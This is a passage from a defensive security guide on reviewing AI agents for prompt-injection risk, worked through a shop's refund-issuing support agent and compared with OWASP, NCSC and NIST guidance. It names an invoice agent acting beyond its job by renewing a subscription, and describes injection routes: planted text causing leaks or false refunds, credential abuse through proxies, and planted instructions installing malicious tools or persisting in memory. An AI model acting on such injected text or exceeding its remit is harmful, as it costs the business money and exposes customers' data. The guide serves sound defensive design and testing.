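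1 × 1 × 2 = 2 routes

There is also only one path to an improper refund now. Staff can answer the eight parcel questions, or the shop can add a tool that takes an order number and returns one of the courier's fixed status codes. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar calls this kind of tool "sealed". A separate process holds the credential and makes the call in a fixed form, so the agent can choose the tool and the values it passes but not the web address.

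The count of two routes assumes that the shop also stops the nightly job that copies resolved tickets into the help articles, so staff write new articles themselves. If the job keeps running, the agent has four routes.

For the tools that remain, David C recommends a simple principle that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. The support agent reads a customer's text, and a customer may see their own record, receive replies from the shop and ask for refunds on their own orders. The shop rewrites the tools to match:

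| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Opens the current ticket | Unchanged |
| `search_kb` | Searches the help articles | Unchanged, but only staff write the articles |
| `read_customer_record` | Opens any record the model names | Opens only the verified customer's record |
| `fetch_url` | Loads any web page | Removed |
| `send_reply` | Emails any address the model supplies | Emails only the verified customer, in plain text without web addresses |
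| `issue_refund` | Refunds any order the model names | Refunds only that customer's orders, to the original payment method, up to $100 |

Ordinary code, instead of the model, now supplies the customer's name and email address from their sign-in, so an injection can't change them. An attacker can forge the sender's address on an email, so a customer who writes by email has to follow a link and sign in before the agent opens a record.

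Both remaining routes now lead back to the verified customer. One sends customers their own details, and the other refunds their own orders.

The principle has a gap when a ticket contains someone else's words. If a customer forwards a stranger's message, the agent reads it with the customer's privileges. The stranger could perhaps get an order refunded that the customer wanted to keep, but couldn't receive any money or data. The shop must also keep one customer's text out of another's session, so it starts a fresh session for each ticket and gives the agent no memory.

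### Setting the limits

OpenAI suggests measuring an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Before the redesign, the support agent could email every customer's record to a stranger. Afterwards, the worst it can do in one call is pay a false refund of $100 or send a customer a misleading message.

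These limits should be as close as possible to what they protect. If the agent's credential can open every record and only the tool's code narrows the request, one bug in that code exposes every customer's record. The shop therefore has the customer database issue a credential that opens one record and expires when the session ends. The tool's process holds the credential and keeps it out of the model's context.

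Keeping a credential out of the model's context isn't enough if the agent can still write the whole web request. McKerchar points out that a manipulated agent could send a request through a general-purpose proxy to the attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the credential. Sealed tools prevent this because they fix the destination.

The payment system enforces the $100 limit and also caps the agent's refunds at $200 a month per customer and $2,000 a day overall. A refund counts toward the monthly and daily totals as soon as the agent requests it.

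A payment can be within its limit and still be for the wrong purpose. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are permitted, but signing contracts isn't part of the agent's job. Similarly, the support agent might use a refund to calm an angry customer whose order was fine. The shop's code can require a delivered order, a date within the returns period and one of a few standard reasons, but it can't check whether the reason is true.

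Refunds above $100 go to a manager, who sees the shop's own records on the order. McKerchar adds that the agent shouldn't be able to imitate or replay the approval. A chat message with a unique code for each request is a reasonable start. A passkey is stronger because it ties the approval to the manager's own device.

Some supporters of removing a power would reject this design and have the agent draft every refund for an employee to pay. They read Meta's rule strictly, so an agent that reads strangers' tickets and pays even $20 unsupervised still holds all three powers. A supporter of separation would have a quarantined model read the ticket and return only an order number and a category. Someone who trusts automated checks might keep `fetch_url` behind a classifier. The $100 limit is the better choice for this shop if its staff already pay small claims without much investigation, because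 the agent then adds little to a loss the shop has long accepted.

### Testing, logging and switching off

The reviewer runs two kinds of attack test. In one, a script replaces the model and makes every call an attacker could want, as Alhindi's did. It tries to open another customer's record, refund $100.01, and request several refunds at once. All of these calls should fail, whichever model the shop uses, and any success blocks release.

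The other kind of test uses the real model and testers who revise their attacks after each failure. The testers should include attacks that stay within the permitted tools, such as a false claim about order 4417, and attacks that take effect only in a later session. Some false claims will succeed, so the team should block release only if a loss exceeds the agreed limits or any private data reaches the wrong person. A team that had kept broader powers for its agent would instead need to set and justify a maximum attack success rate.

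At a minimum, OpenAI recommends logging:

- who started the task, and which agent carried it out
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced or removed
- each tool call and its destination
- approvals, and decisions to allow or refuse a call
- the result, and what changed
- a link to the company's other security records

David C goes further, suggesting that a company may need to keep the model's full input and output. This would help an investigator find the planted text but also create a second store of customers' private details. The shop could keep the full text for 30 days, give only a few people access to it, and keep the shorter record for longer.

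Refused calls deserve particular attention. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so refused calls can reveal one before it works. An honest customer should rarely cause a refusal in the redesigned support agent, so three in one session would justify an alert.

OpenAI explains that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. After a session stops, another service may still accept its token, and cancelling the token doesn't halt work already under way. The shop's off switch therefore ends all sessions, cancels their credentials, holds any refunds that haven't left the payment system and sends new tickets to staff. A narrower switch disables only `issue_refund`, so a problem with payments doesn't leave every customer waiting.

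OpenAI recommends rehearsing two incidents before giving an agent much autonomy: a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. The shop should hold a drill on a weekend, when the engineer is away. It should also write down who may switch the agent back on and what they need to see before doing so.

### Accepting the risk that remains

The redesigned agent can still cause four kinds of harm.

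- **False claims.** The agent can lose up to $2,000 a day. If nobody checks refunds at weekends, an attack could cost that much on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday, or $6,000 in total.
- **Stolen accounts.** Someone who has taken over a customer's account can ask the agent for that customer's record. The thief could probably see most of it by signing in to the shop's website, so the agent adds little.
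- **Misleading replies.** A customer can talk the agent into promising a replacement or a discount that the shop doesn't owe.
- **Overlooked paths.** The map may be incomplete, and no payment limit covers a leak through a path that nobody has listed.

The head of support accepts the risk of false claims and misleading replies, because that department's budget pays for them. The executive responsible for customer data accepts the risk of a leak. The engineer and the reviewer shouldn't accept either risk on the company's behalf, since neither bears the loss. If nobody will accept a risk, the shop should restrict the agent further or abandon it. David C similarly suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

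The signatures should lapse after six months even if nothing seems to have changed.

### A form to copy

The team writes the agent's name, its owner, the exact model version and the expiry date at the top.

| Item | Answer or decision | Where the evidence is | Anything blocking release | Signed by, and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map | | | | |
| 2. Combinations | | | | |
| 3. Removal | | | | |
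| 4. Separation | | | | |
| 5. Credentials and limits | | | | |
| 6. Approvals | | | | |
| 7. Attack tests | | | | |
| 8. Logs | | | | |
| 9. Off switch | | | | |
| 10. Remaining risk | | | | |

### Changes that reopen the review

Any change that gives the agent a new power, or gives an outsider a new way to reach it, cancels the affected signatures. The team repeats the items that the change could have made wrong:

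| Change | Example at the shop | Items to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new option on an old one | `send_reply` can attach files | All |
| A new data source, or new authors for an old one | Customers can type delivery notes into their records | 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 |
| Memory | The agent saves notes about past tickets | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10 |
| A sub-agent | Another agent translates foreign tickets | All |
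| A new model | The supplier retires the current version | 7, 10 |
| A looser limit | The refund limit rises to $250 | 5, 6, 7, 10 |

New actions added to existing tools are the easiest to miss. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains write access in an update, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. This requires an allowlist of individual actions, because a company that has approved a whole connector will receive its new actions automatically.

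McKerchar would keep the agent's tools, permitted destinations and credentials in files that only a person can change. The agent may propose a new tool by opening a pull request, and a named reviewer decides whether to merge it. Without this step, a planted instruction could get the agent to install a malicious tool that would affect every later session.

### How official and professional guidance compares

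None of the guidance from OWASP, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a company to complete a review like this one.

OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, publishes ranked lists of software risks. The current edition of its list for agents is dated 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the ten risks on that list and links most of them to known incidents or exploits. Six closely match items in the checklist: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, unsafe communication between agents, and people trusting an agent too much. The checklist is much weaker on supply chain risk, where a tool or server is itself malicious. A company that installs outside tools needs to check their code and origin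 separately.

LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* turns the ten risks into 41 controls, some with automated tests. One control gives each tool a maximum rate of use as well as a list of permitted destinations, which would be a useful addition to item 5. But passing a test can be weak evidence that an agent is protected. One test for agents on Anthropic's managed service checks whether their instructions tell them to treat incoming text as untrusted, which is among the weakest defences available. Another test always fails, because the service offers no way to add the safeguard it checks for. A company should therefore look at what each test measures before relying on the result.

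OWASP also updated its ranking of risks for language-model applications in general in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, "excessive agency", which means giving agents more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP (2026) weighed expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for this edition. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, said that expert opinion and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. This is a good reason to remove tools near the start of a review.

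In September, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which defines points where outside software can enforce a company's policies while an agent runs. If suppliers adopt it, a company could move its limits from one agent platform to another without rewriting them, though the company would still have to decide what those limits should be.

The NCSC's advice, an article by David C from December 2025, lists steps under developer awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. Both the article and the checklist mainly recommend using ordinary software to constrain what the system can do. The article also recommends training developers, which the checklist leaves out, and a company whose engineers have never heard of prompt injection should start with that training. David C warns buyers to beware of any product sold as a way to "stop" prompt injection, so such a claim from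 a supplier shouldn't count as evidence at item 7.

NIST has published the least for companies to follow. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established security practices still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters also wanted government guidance on how to adapt them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new one.

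NIST is working on a series of "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, including single agents and teams of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. The overlays will be guidelines. A company that already uses NIST's catalogue should compare its checklist with the agent overlays when they appear, but has no reason to delay its own review until then.

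### Agents that are already running

A company with dozens of agents can't complete all ten items for every agent at once, so it should start with those that combine all three powers. It should rank these by how much harm they could do without another decision, how hard that harm would be to reverse, and how easily an outsider could reach them. In the shop's company-wide table, the original support agent comes first, because anyone can email it and a leaked customer record can't be recalled. The payroll assistant comes next if it reads the wiki where the press monitor posts. The CV screener and the press monitor can wait because they have only two powers each, and the handbook search goes last.

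McKerchar proposes a timetable for security teams:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| This week | List every agent's tools and credentials, log tool calls and network connections, and install the company's usual security software on machines that run agents |
| This month | Replace long-lived credentials where this is easy, require approval for irreversible actions, and improve sandboxes |
| This quarter | Turn the most sensitive connections into sealed tools, review new tools before installation, and monitor for unusual traffic |

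The first week's tasks provide information but don't restrict any agent, so one with all three powers could keep them for another month. The company should therefore also remove or block one power from each such agent in the first week, before its full review. This means switching off `fetch_url` for the support agent and limiting its replies to the address on the customer's account, and cutting off the payroll assistant's access to the wiki. Either change might be inconvenient, but the owner can restore the power if the review supports it.

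Agents that read web pages are a sensible place to look for urgent cases. McKerchar cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. McKerchar acknowledges that the best-known attacks on companies' agents are still mostly researchers' demonstrations, so a company has some time to do this properly.

An agent that has already been in use may have been attacked. Removing a power today doesn't delete an instruction that the agent saved to its memory last month, so the team should inspect or clear the memory before the agent's next session. The team should also search network records for addresses that nobody recognises.

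People have also come to depend on the agent. Usage records can show which tools it hasn't called in 90 days, and the company can usually remove those without complaint, though the owner should check for tasks that happen only once a year. If a tool is in daily use, the owner needs a replacement ready before removing it permanently, or employees may connect a less controlled agent of their own. An agent that nobody will own should be the easiest to deal with, because the company can switch it off, cancel its credentials and wait to see whether anyone asks for it back.
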